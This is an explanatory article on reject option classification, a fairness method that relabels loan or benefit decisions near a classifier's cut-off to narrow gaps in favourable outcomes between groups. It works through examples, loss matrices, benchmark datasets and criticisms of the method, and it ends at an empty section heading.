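# Reject option classification: changing decisions near the cut-off to balance favourable outcomes between groups

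## Scores, cut-offs and gaps between groups

Reject option classification adjusts an automatic classifier's decisions to make the rates of favourable outcomes more equal between two groups, for instance the shares of men and of women who get a loan. Without changing the classifier itself, it gives applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off the favourable outcome if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one if they belong to the advantaged group. Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed the method in 2012. Papers often shorten its name to ROC, which also refers to a kind of curve in machine learning. The method belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of how automatic decisions affect different groups, and most disputes about it depend on a few terms from that field.

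### From a record to a decision

A bank that wants to automate its loan decisions can use its records of past borrowers, which show each person's income, length of employment, existing debts and missed payments, and whether they repaid the loan. A learning algorithm fits a formula to these records, called a classifier, that predicts repayment from the other information. The classifier gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that they belong to the favourable class, here the people who repay. The bank then picks a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.72 gets the loan and one who scores 0.44 does not.

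The cut-off does not have to be 0.5. That value minimises the number of errors by putting each applicant in the more likely class, but lenders rarely mind all errors equally. If a loan to a defaulter costs k times as much as turning away a good borrower, lending pays on average only where the probability of repayment p satisfies p/(1−p) > k. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give an example using American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly set the cut-off for prime-rate loans at 620, and at that score 82% of people avoid a serious default on any of their accounts over the next 18 to 24 months. A lender who breaks even at that score is treating a loan to a defaulter as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as turning away a good borrower.

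These calculations work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 should repay. A classifier can rank applicants well without being calibrated. Squaring every score keeps the applicants in the same order but moves those at 0.6 to 0.36. A cut-off of 0.5 would then reject them, although 60% of them still repay. Without calibration, a score near 0.5 does not reliably identify an applicant whose repayment is in doubt.

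### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 950 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay and 50 would default, a bank that approves everyone is right 95% of the time without distinguishing those who would repay from those who would default. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of favourable cases and the share of unfavourable cases that the classifier gets right. For this bank, those shares are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would achieve on average.

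If the bank uses a classifier that refuses 40 of the 50 defaulters but also wrongly refuses 150 of the 950 good borrowers, accuracy falls to 84% and balanced accuracy rises to 82%. Compared with using no classifier, that is 11 points worse on accuracy and 32 points better on balanced accuracy. A claim that a fairness method lowers "accuracy" by two points therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

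### Measuring a gap

Neither number measures differences between groups. To find those, the bank has to split its applicants by a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race on which the law or ordinary ethics forbids discrimination, and count again within each group. The following invented example has 100 applicants in each group.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
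| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 28 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 12 | 12 |
| All approved | 60 | 40 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. With rates of 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the selection-rate gap is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) calls this difference the discrimination of the classifier. Other authors call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity. Some software subtracts the first group's rate from the second's, so a disadvantage for the second group appears as a negative number.

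Equal opportunity, a criterion from Hardt and colleagues, requires that people who would repay get loans equally often in both groups. The share of these people who get loans is the true positive rate. In the table it is 48/60, or 80%, for the advantaged group and 28/40, or 70%, for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 10 percentage points. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, the shares of people who would default but get a loan. These are 12/40, or 30%, for the advantaged group and 12/60, or 20%, for the disadvantaged group, so the advantaged group is favoured here too. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the absolute differences in the two rates, which gives 0.20 in this example on a scale from 0 to 2.

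The bank cannot generally have all of these at once. The trouble comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that would in fact repay, which are 60% and 40%. Each group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the remainder. If the bank achieves equalised odds, the selection-rate gap becomes

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

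A bank has 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in the advantaged group and 40 in the disadvantaged group would repay. If it approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it approves 56 people from the advantaged group and 44 from the disadvantaged group, a gap of 12 points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal repayment rates or if the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as good borrowers, which would make the classifier useless. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalised odds and leave a gap of 20 points.

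Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out perfect predictions when the groups' true outcome rates differ. They add that a bank could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. But equal opportunity relies on the recorded outcomes being sound. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose files show companies favouring Caucasian men for board positions. In those files "suitable" means "a company hired this person", and a classifier with equal true positive rates on such labels can still reproduce the old preference. The selection-rate gap doesn't use the labels, so it avoids this problem but ignores useful information when the labels are sound.

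The measures require different cut-offs in the American credit data. Among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants qualified much less often than white or Asian applicants when one cut-off applied to all races. This order reversed when Hardt and colleagues chose cut-offs that equalised the selection rates. They also cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that scores calibrated within each group do not, in general, satisfy equalised odds.

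### Three datasets

Researchers can rarely test on a bank's own records, so they use public data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found the Adult dataset in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 7,214 | 1,000 |
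| Origin | US population survey, 1994 | Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | Bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 |
| To predict | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Punctual repayment |
| Share in the favourable class | about 25% | about 55% | 70% |
| Usual protected attributes | Sex, race, age | Race, sex | Sex, age |

In the Adult dataset, the "favourable outcome" is a prediction that a person earns more than $50,000, not a decision such as granting a loan. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that both accuracy and fairness results change with this arbitrary threshold. Kamiran and Calders measured a gap of 19.45 percentage points between the shares of men and women recorded as earning more than $50,000. Because three quarters of the people are in the low-income class, a rule that predicts low income for everyone has an accuracy of about 75% and a balanced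 accuracy of 50%.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The data come from an outside audit of that tool for racial bias, and the favourable outcome is a prediction of no reoffending. However, the labels record new arrests rather than new offences, and arrests depend on where the police patrol and whom they watch. Fabris and colleagues conclude that a classifier with equal true positive rates on these data may not be fair in practice.

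German Credit has the most awkward flaws of the three. Everyone in it had already received a loan, and whoever assembled it included extra bad loans to even up the classes. Worse, its column for marital status and sex uses a single code for single men and for women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. The code for foreign workers is also reversed. Many papers still report results by sex, which Fabris and colleagues would treat as noisy at best. Grouping by age is safer. Le Quy and colleagues found that 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under were bad risks, against 27.2% of older borrowers.

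### Why deleting the attribute does not close the gap

Removing sex or race from the records before training may barely narrow the gap between groups. Kamiran and Calders tested this obvious remedy with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. On Adult, the selection-rate gap between men and women was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. The gap fell from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German Credit, and from 40.14 to 38.07 on a dataset of crime rates in American communities. Deletion helped much only on Dutch census data, where it roughly halved a gap of 34.91 points.

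The other columns reveal which group a person belongs to. Adult has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife". Le Quy and colleagues note that a postal code can stand in for race in American data. If sex helps a learning algorithm predict income, substitutes for sex will help too, and the algorithm will use them without anybody intending it.

Bantilan (2018), in *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, shows the same effect on German Credit with logistic regression, a simpler kind of classifier. Removing the columns for sex narrowed the gap between men and women from 9.2 to 7.2 points, and removing the foreign-worker column narrowed the gap between foreign workers and others from 26.4 to 26.3. Because of the faulty codes, these figures aren't reliable evidence about women or foreigners in the 1970s, but they show how little the gaps change when a column is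 removed and others correlated with it remain.

One could also delete the columns correlated with group membership. Le Quy and colleagues warn that this may remove much of the data's usefulness for prediction, and when Kamiran and Calders removed correlated columns one by one, accuracy fell along with the gap between groups. A bank that keeps no record of group membership also cannot find out whether it has a gap.

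### Where to intervene, and what to do with doubtful cases

Methods that narrow the gap act at one of three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the learning itself, for example by adding a penalty for unequal selection rates. Post-processing changes the outputs of a classifier that has already been trained. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and only 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once. Yet post-processing is often the only choice for a bank that bought its classifier from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

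Reject option classification is a post-processing method named after an older idea unrelated to fairness. A classifier with an ordinary reject option withholds its decision when an error is too likely, and the case can go to a human expert. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. It distinguishes ambiguous cases, where people with similar records turn out differently, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Looking for scores close to the cut-off will catch the ambiguous cases but may well miss the novel ones, which can still score near 0 or 1.

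Chow's rule sets the width of the zone in which decisions are withheld. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld decision a penalty of c. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approval has an expected penalty of 1−p and refusal has an expected penalty of p. Approval is therefore better than withholding only when p is above 1−c, and refusal only when p is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier approves above 0.8, refuses below 0.2 and withholds its decision in between. The zone shrinks to nothing as c rises towards 0.5, because even the most doubtful decision then has an expected penalty no higher than that of withholding. The rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018)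 calls impossible in practice. Poorly calibrated scores will put the wrong people in the zone.

With an ordinary reject option, a loan officer at the bank has to review the doubtful cases. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, keep the zone of doubtful cases but decide them automatically. They discard the classifier's label for each one, as Chow would, and then assign a new label according to the applicant's group.

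## How the relabelling rule works

The four-step algorithm that Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012 takes three inputs for each decision: the applicant's score p, the applicant's group, and a number θ between 0.5 and 1 that the bank chooses beforehand.

1. Take the larger of p and 1−p, written max[p, 1−p]. This is the estimated probability of the likelier class. It is 0.72 for an applicant who scores 0.72, and 0.56 for one who scores 0.44.
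2. Compare that number with θ. If max[p, 1−p] ≤ θ, the applicant is in the band, and the classifier's own decision no longer counts.
3. Inside the band, approve members of the disadvantaged group and refuse members of the advantaged group.
4. Outside the band, apply the usual rule: approve if p is above 0.5, and otherwise refuse.

The condition in step 2 holds exactly when p lies between 1−θ and θ. This band is centred on 0.5, with a margin of θ−0.5 on each side. If θ = 0.6, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If θ = 0.5, it contains only the score 0.5, so almost every decision stays the same.

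These steps involve no training. The bank needs recorded outcomes to choose a sensible θ, but not to apply the rule to a new applicant. The rule works with any classifier that produces probability scores, as Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets*, a set of information sheets on fairness methods. It requires exactly two outcomes and two groups, so a bank concerned about both sex and age would have to sort every combination of the two into either the disadvantaged or the advantaged group.

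### A worked example with ten people

Weerts, in *Post-processing Algorithms*, illustrates the rule with ten invented people who may receive a benefit. Five of the six citizens belong to the favourable class, compared with one of the four non-citizens, so the non-citizens are the disadvantaged group. Weerts works through θ = 0.7, and the results for smaller values follow from the same data. In the table, "yes" means the person gets the benefit.

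| Person | Group | Recorded class | Score | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.67 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citizen | Favourable | 0.99 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Citizen | Favourable | 0.92 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | Citizen | Favourable | 0.92 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Citizen | Favourable | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | Citizen | Unfavourable | 0.66 | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
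| 8 | Citizen | Favourable | 0.66 | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| 4 | Non-citizen | Favourable | 0.72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Non-citizen | Unfavourable | 0.44 | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| 9 | Non-citizen | Unfavourable | 0.32 | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 6 | Non-citizen | Unfavourable | 0.09 | no | no | no | no |

At θ = 0.5, these are the classifier's own decisions. All six citizens get the benefit but only one non-citizen does, so the selection-rate gap is 0.75. The classifier's only mistake is approving person 7.

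| θ | Band | Decisions changed | Accuracy | Citizens approved | Non-citizens approved | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | none | 9/10 | 6/6 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.40–0.60 | 5 | 8/10 | 6/6 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.33–0.67 | 5, 7, 8 | 8/10 | 4/6 | 2/4 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.30–0.70 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 7/10 | 4/6 | 3/4 | −0.08 |

Widening the band to θ = 0.6 adds person 5, who gains the benefit. This is a second mistake according to the records. Widening it to θ = 0.67 adds persons 7 and 8, who both score 0.66 and lose the benefit. Refusing person 7 corrects the classifier's original mistake, but refusing person 8 creates a new one, so accuracy stays at 8/10 while the gap falls by a third on its 0-to-1 scale. On these data, there is no reason to prefer θ = 0.6 to θ = 0.67.

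At θ = 0.7, person 9 also gets the benefit, so non-citizens now get it more often than citizens. The gap is closer to zero than before, but the rule has made another mistake. No value of θ makes the gap exactly zero in this example. The next decision to change is person 2's, at θ = 0.9, which moves the gap to −0.25. At θ = 0.99, every non-citizen gets the benefit and every citizen is refused.

These jumps are partly due to the small size of the example, in which one non-citizen is a quarter of the group. A large bank can also see them if its classifier gives many people the same score, as a decision tree does for everyone who ends up at the same final branch.

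The example also contains the conflict between fairness measures described earlier. Before any relabelling, all six people in the favourable class got the benefit, so the classifier satisfied equal opportunity while leaving a gap of 0.75 in selection rates. Once person 8 loses the benefit, the true positive rate is 4/5 for citizens and 1/1 for non-citizens. (With a single non-citizen in the favourable class, that second rate is not much of a statistic.)

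### From loss matrices to two cut-offs

Kamiran and colleagues give a second description of the rule, in terms of the costs of errors. A classifier that simply picks the likelier class treats every error as equally bad, with a loss of 1. Their version keeps a loss of 1 for one kind of error in each group and raises the other to θ/(1−θ), which is more than 1 whenever θ is above 0.5. For the bank, the two loss matrices look like this:

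| | Disadvantaged: approve | Disadvantaged: refuse | Advantaged: approve | Advantaged: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | θ/(1−θ) | 0 | 1 |
| Would default | 1 | 0 | θ/(1−θ) | 0 |

The expensive error is refusing a good borrower in the disadvantaged group, and lending to a defaulter in the advantaged group.

Suppose the bank now makes whichever decision has the lower expected loss. For a disadvantaged applicant with score p, approval goes wrong with probability 1−p and costs 1 when it does. Refusal goes wrong with probability p and costs θ/(1−θ). Approval is better when

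1−p < pθ/(1−θ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−θ gives 1−θ−p+pθ < pθ. The term pθ cancels, which leaves

p > 1−θ.

For an advantaged applicant, approval has an expected loss of (1−p)θ/(1−θ) and refusal an expected loss of p. The same steps give

p > θ.

The four steps of the algorithm are equivalent to using a cut-off of 1−θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for the advantaged group. With θ = 0.6, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 0.6, and the more serious error is weighted 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as heavily as the other. This ratio rises to 2.3 at θ = 0.7, 4 at θ = 0.8 and 9 at θ = 0.9.

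This is an instance of a general principle from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). When errors have unequal costs, it can be right to act as if the less likely class were the true one. Elkan's example is a bank that blocks a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that only one number in a two-class cost matrix affects the decisions. In the earlier lending example, that number was k, the cost of a loan to a defaulter relative to the cost of turning away a good borrower. At θ = 0.6, k is 1.5 for the advantaged group and 1/1.5, or 0.67, for the disadvantaged group. These differ by a factor of 2.25, so the figure of 1.5 somewhat understates how differently the rule treats the groups.

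The losses are also a poor guide to what the rule costs a bank. Elkan criticises a matrix of the same form that comes with the German Credit data, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing someone has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not that person would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The mistake doesn't affect the choice between approval and refusal, because the comparison is the same whether the profit on a good customer is counted as a loss from refusal or a gain from approval. It does matter when someone adds up the losses and treats the total as the amount the bank has lost.

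### The link to the ordinary reject option

The loss matrices explain the decisions inside the band, and the band's limits come from Chow's rule for withholding decisions. Kamiran and colleagues set the penalty for a withheld decision at 1−θ, which is c in the earlier notation. The example with c = 0.2 therefore corresponds to θ = 0.8 and a band from 0.2 to 0.8. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves that these limits minimise the expected penalty for any data distribution, provided the true probabilities are known.

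The analogy is limited because reject option classification decides every case, so the bank never incurs the penalty of 1−θ. The penalty only sets the width of the band. The two loss matrices better describe what happens to the applicants.

The cost ratios are correct only if the scores are calibrated. Elkan points out that naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the columns of a record as independent within each class, usually ranks people well but gives scores too close to 0 or 1, so few people score between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule still applies two cut-offs to the scores, but they no longer correspond to counting one error 1.5 times as much as the other. This is a practical concern because Kamiran and colleagues used naive Bayes as one of their classifiers.

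### Whose outcome changes, and in what order

Within the band, the rule changes the outcome only for disadvantaged applicants whom the classifier would have refused and advantaged applicants whom it would have approved. With θ = 0.7, a non-citizen with a score of 0.6 would be in the band and get the benefit, as before. All four people in the widest band in Weerts's example get a different outcome, but a band usually also includes people whose outcomes stay the same, so counting everyone in it usually overstates the number of changed decisions.

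As θ rises, the cut-off falls for the disadvantaged group and rises for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's selection rate therefore never falls, and the advantaged group's never rises. This means the gap between the rates never widens in its original direction, although it can pass zero and grow in the other direction. Accuracy doesn't move in one consistent direction, as the example of person 7 showed.

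Within each group, citizens or non-citizens, the rule never refuses someone while approving a person with a lower score. This can happen between the groups. At θ = 0.7, for example, person 9 gets the benefit with a score of 0.32, while persons 7 and 8 are refused with 0.66.

The rule involves no chance, so two applicants in the same group with the same score always get the same decision, and repeating the calculation for an applicant gives the same result. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a well-known way of achieving equalised odds that instead picks at random which individuals' predictions to flip.

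The bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Kamiran and colleagues train their classifiers without the protected attribute, so the scores do not use it directly, and then use it in the final step. They argue that it is impossible to control discrimination without this information when the only available data are discriminatory. AIF360, a free software toolkit for fairness methods, also requires the attribute for every prediction. A lender that does not collect it cannot run the rule, even if it gets a good value of θ from elsewhere.

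### Why the two cut-offs move together

A single θ moves both cut-offs away from 0.5 by the same distance. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe the method more loosely, as a pair of group-specific cut-offs that remove the selection-rate gap while staying as close as possible to 0.5. Under their notation, one cut-off could move further than the other. The original algorithm doesn't allow this, which is a disadvantage when the groups differ in size.

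*FairRR* (2024) gives the cut-offs that maximise accuracy for a given selection-rate gap. Each cut-off shifts from 0.5 in inverse proportion to its group's share of the population. If the advantaged group makes up 80% of applicants and the disadvantaged group 20%, raising the first group's cut-off by 0.05, to 0.55, goes with lowering the second's by 0.20, to 0.30. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because one changed decision has more effect on a small group's selection rate. In the ten-person example, approving one more non-citizen narrows the gap by 25 points, while refusing one more citizen narrows it by about 17. It is therefore worth accepting a less certain change in the smaller group. Reject option classification shifts both cut-offs equally, which matches this optimum only when the groups are equally large and the scores are the true probabilities.

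### Averaging the scores of several classifiers

The bank may have more than one classifier. Kamiran and colleagues combine their scores into one before applying the rule:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where p₁ to pₖ are the scores from the k classifiers and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. The weights can be proportional to each classifier's accuracy, or all equal, in which case p is the plain average. Everything after that is unchanged.

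Suppose three classifiers score a disadvantaged applicant at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.51, with θ = 0.6. Using the first classifier alone, the bank would refuse, since 0.30 is below the band. With the second it would approve because 0.45 is in the band, and with the third it would approve even without the relabelling rule. The average score is 0.42, which is in the band, so the bank would approve when it combines all three. If the classifiers are 85%, 80% and 75% accurate, weighting by accuracy also gives 0.42. Such weights make little difference unless some classifiers are much worse than the others.

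Kamiran and colleagues compare such a combination to a panel of experts with different biases, whose joint verdict should be more reliable than any single expert's. But averaging can hide disagreement between the classifiers. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average as three scores of 0.5, although in the first case two classifiers are confident and contradict each other. A variant of the method uses this disagreement directly instead of the average.

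### Other meanings of θ, and scores on the edge

The meaning of θ varies between papers and software. In *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, θ is the margin, so θ = 0.1 describes the same band as θ = 0.6 in Kamiran and colleagues' notation. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes an R package, also uses θ for the margin and allows cut-offs other than 0.5. In its example, a cut-off of 0.6 and θ = 0.1 give a band from 0.5 to 0.7. AIF360 calls this quantity the margin, without using the symbol.

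The R package also changes the scores, moving an affected applicant's score to the same distance on the other side of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, an advantaged applicant at 0.66 moves to 0.34 and one at 0.55 moves to 0.45. Both are refused, as the rule requires, but the applicant who scored higher now scores lower. Anyone who later ranks people by the new scores would get the order within the group wrong. AIF360 changes only the decisions.

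Sources also differ on whether a score exactly on the edge belongs to the band. Kamiran and colleagues write ≤ θ when they define the band and < θ when they discuss its losses. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, uses < θ. The choice matters in the ten-person example with θ = 0.66, where persons 7 and 8 sit exactly on the edge. With ≤ they lose the benefit and the gap is 0.17, while with < they keep it and the gap is 0.50. The AIF360 code includes the upper edge in the band but not the lower edge, so applicants in both groups must score strictly above their group's cut-off to be approved.

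## Reasons for changing the uncertain cases

A bank could narrow its selection-rate gap by reversing its classifier's decisions at any score, including refusals at 0.1 and approvals at 0.9. Three arguments favour reversing decisions near the cut-off: doing so reduces accuracy least, past discrimination probably had the most effect there, and the applicants are nearly tied on merit. These arguments rest on different premises, so a bank can accept one and reject the others.

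### The cost of reversing a decision

Suppose each score p is calibrated and the cut-off is 0.5. A decision that follows the score is right with probability max[p, 1−p], and the opposite decision is right with probability min[p, 1−p]. Reversing the decision therefore lowers expected accuracy by the difference, |1−2p|.

| Score | Chance that refusal is right | Chance that approval is right | Cost of approving instead |
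|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Approving one applicant with a predicted repayment probability of 0.10 adds as many expected errors as approving forty at 0.49. The effect is symmetric around the cut-off, so refusing someone at 0.51 adds a net 0.02 expected errors, the same as approving someone at 0.49. If the bank refuses 100 advantaged applicants at 0.51, it avoids about 49 defaults but turns away about 51 people who would have repaid, so accuracy hardly changes.

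Kamiran and colleagues conclude that, for any θ, the expected loss of accuracy is "the minimum possible". This is true if the alternatives must also narrow the gap by reversing the same number of decisions. The rule reverses every decision within the margin that would narrow the gap, so any other set of the same size would include someone whose predicted probability is further from 0.5. But a bank usually wants to narrow the gap by a certain amount, however many reversals that takes. The rule can then lose more accuracy than necessary, because it uses the same margin for both groups, which minimises the loss only when the groups are the same size.

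For example, a bank might have 800 advantaged and 200 disadvantaged applicants, with each group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each 0.01-wide band of scores near the cut-off then contains eight advantaged and two disadvantaged applicants. The bank wants to narrow the gap in favourable outcomes between the groups by 10 percentage points.

| | Equal margins | Unequal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged approvals reversed | 40 (0.50 to 0.55) | 16 (0.50 to 0.52) |
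| Disadvantaged refusals reversed | 10 (0.45 to 0.50) | 16 (0.42 to 0.50) |
| Narrowing of the gap, in points | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Expected extra errors | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The unequal margins achieve the same result with fewer reversals and fewer errors.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley prove that approving the highest-scoring refused applicants in the disadvantaged group and refusing the lowest-scoring approved applicants in the advantaged group narrows the gap in approval rates to a given size with the least loss of accuracy. The proof assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. It supports changing decisions near the cut-off within each group, but not using the same margin for both groups.

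They also show what can happen when a method uses group membership in training but not in the final decision. In their simulated hiring data, past decisions depended only on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. The method brought the hiring rates of women and men close together by favouring applicants with long hair. As a result, it turned down some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired.

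The accuracy calculation also requires scores to be calibrated within each group. If disadvantaged applicants who score 0.45 actually repay 30% of the time, approving one lowers expected accuracy by 0.40 instead of 0.10. If they repay 60% of the time, approving one raises it by 0.20.

Finally, the reversals that cost the lender least are near 0.5 only if the two kinds of error are equally costly. If a default costs k times as much as turning away a good borrower, the break-even score is t = k/(1+k), and reversing the decision on an applicant with score p costs (1+k)|p−t|, measured in good borrowers turned away. The prime lender described earlier breaks even at 0.82, so k is about 4.6. Approving someone at 0.80 costs this lender 0.11, and approving someone at 0.50 costs 1.78. Defrance and colleagues place the band where uncertainty is highest, which is correct for a cut-off of 0.5. Most applicants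 who score 0.82 would repay, and the doubt is about whether lending to them is worthwhile.

### Where a biased decision maker changes the outcome

The cost argument assumes that the records are correct, but a biased decision maker may have produced them. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a simple model of how this could happen. An admissions officer first gives each applicant an objective merit score r. The officer then adds a fixed amount b for a man or subtracts it for a woman, and accepts everyone whose adjusted score is above the cut-off.

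With a cut-off of 0.5 and b = 0.05, a woman with a merit score of 0.53 drops to 0.48 and misses out, while a man with 0.47 rises to 0.52 and gets in. The officer makes the wrong decision only for women with merit scores between 0.50 and 0.55 and men with merit scores between 0.45 and 0.50. Accepting women with adjusted scores above 0.45 and men with adjusted scores above 0.55 would correct all these decisions, since r−b is above 0.5−b exactly when r is above 0.5. Reject option classification with a margin of 0.05 uses the same two cut-offs.

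Žliobaitė and colleagues take the idea from experiments described in Hart's 2005 law review article on unconscious discrimination. Hiring experiments also support it. In these, white participants treated black and white candidates alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated when the right decision was less obvious. Not every later experiment has found this pattern.

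Kamiran and colleagues apply the model to a classifier trained on biased records. They let the classifier's score stand in, roughly, for the officer's adjusted score, and the margin, which they write as η, for b. This gives them a way to flag suspicious records. A disadvantaged person with the unfavourable label has a discrimination potential of

score − (0.5 − η),

and an advantaged person with the favourable label has a favouritism potential of

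(0.5 + η) − score.

A negative discrimination potential means that discrimination is not suspected. With η = 0.1, a refused woman who scores 0.48 has a potential of 0.08, one who scores 0.42 has 0.02, and one who scores 0.30 has none. An auditor could start with the highest values, but they are not probabilities of discrimination. In the officer model, for example, every refused woman with an adjusted score between 0.45 and 0.50 suffered discrimination, wherever her score fell in that range.

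The definitions also do not fit well with the idea that the suspicious cases are near the cut-off, because they refer to the labels in the dataset, which can contradict the score. A woman whom the officer refused although the classifier gives her 0.95 is arguably the most suspicious case, yet her score is far from the cut-off. Her potential would be 0.55, above the maximum of 0.5 that Kamiran and colleagues state.

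The weakest step in the argument is from the officer to the classifier. Because the scores do not use sex directly, the officer's bias can lower women's scores relative to men's only through columns correlated with sex. If no column contained information about sex, a man and a woman with the same merit would get the same score, and there would be no bias to correct. The right margin depends on how much of b gets into the scores, which nobody observes. Kamiran and colleagues suggest asking an expert to examine cases near the cut-off, or estimating η from a non-discriminatory dataset, but a bank with a large enough dataset of that kind could train the classifier on it instead.

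The model's other premises are also open to doubt. Kamiran and colleagues accept that officers may differ in how biased they are, and b may be large enough to affect people with strong applications. Some officers may penalise women without favouring men, and refusing men just above the cut-off would then not correct any bias. The merit score may also be biased. If a woman's previous manager gave her unfairly poor reviews, an officer who reads them objectively will still underrate her.

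### Bias at every score

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies bias that isn't limited to borderline cases. In one of its models, each favourable case in the disadvantaged group has the same probability of being mislabelled as unfavourable, however strong the case. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) likewise allows labels to be biased for any kind of person. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) cites an American health care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients at the same level of predicted risk.

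Bias can lower every score in a group but change decisions mainly near the cut-off. If 30% of the disadvantaged group's favourable cases are wrongly labelled unfavourable, an applicant's score falls from p to 0.7p. The fall is largest for the highest scores, but with a cut-off of 0.50, someone who drops from 0.90 to 0.63 still gets the loan. The applicants who lose out have true probabilities between 0.50 and 0.71, which become scores between 0.35 and 0.50. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 0.35 restores the right decisions.

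The bias here keeps everyone in the group in the same order, so the people who need a different decision are next to the cut-off. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* shows that several common models of biased data preserve this order. Favier and colleagues similarly find that correcting the scores in their models amounts to choosing a separate cut-off for each group.

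This argument supports changing decisions for a range of scores next to the cut-off, but the range need not be narrow or symmetrical. In the example, no advantaged applicant needs a different decision. If half of the favourable cases had the wrong label, the disadvantaged group's cut-off would have to fall to 0.25. Some kinds of bias also change the order within a group. An employer who penalises only women with young children may rank them below less qualified women, and no single cut-off for women can correct that order.

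Even when some pair of cut-offs would work, identifying it requires knowledge from outside the data. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset of 90 men and 90 women, in which 56% of the men and 44% of the women have the favourable label. They assume that the true share is the same for both sexes and that biased labelling produced the difference. Under those assumptions, the data are consistent with any true share from one third to two thirds.

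### When a fairness target restores the right decisions

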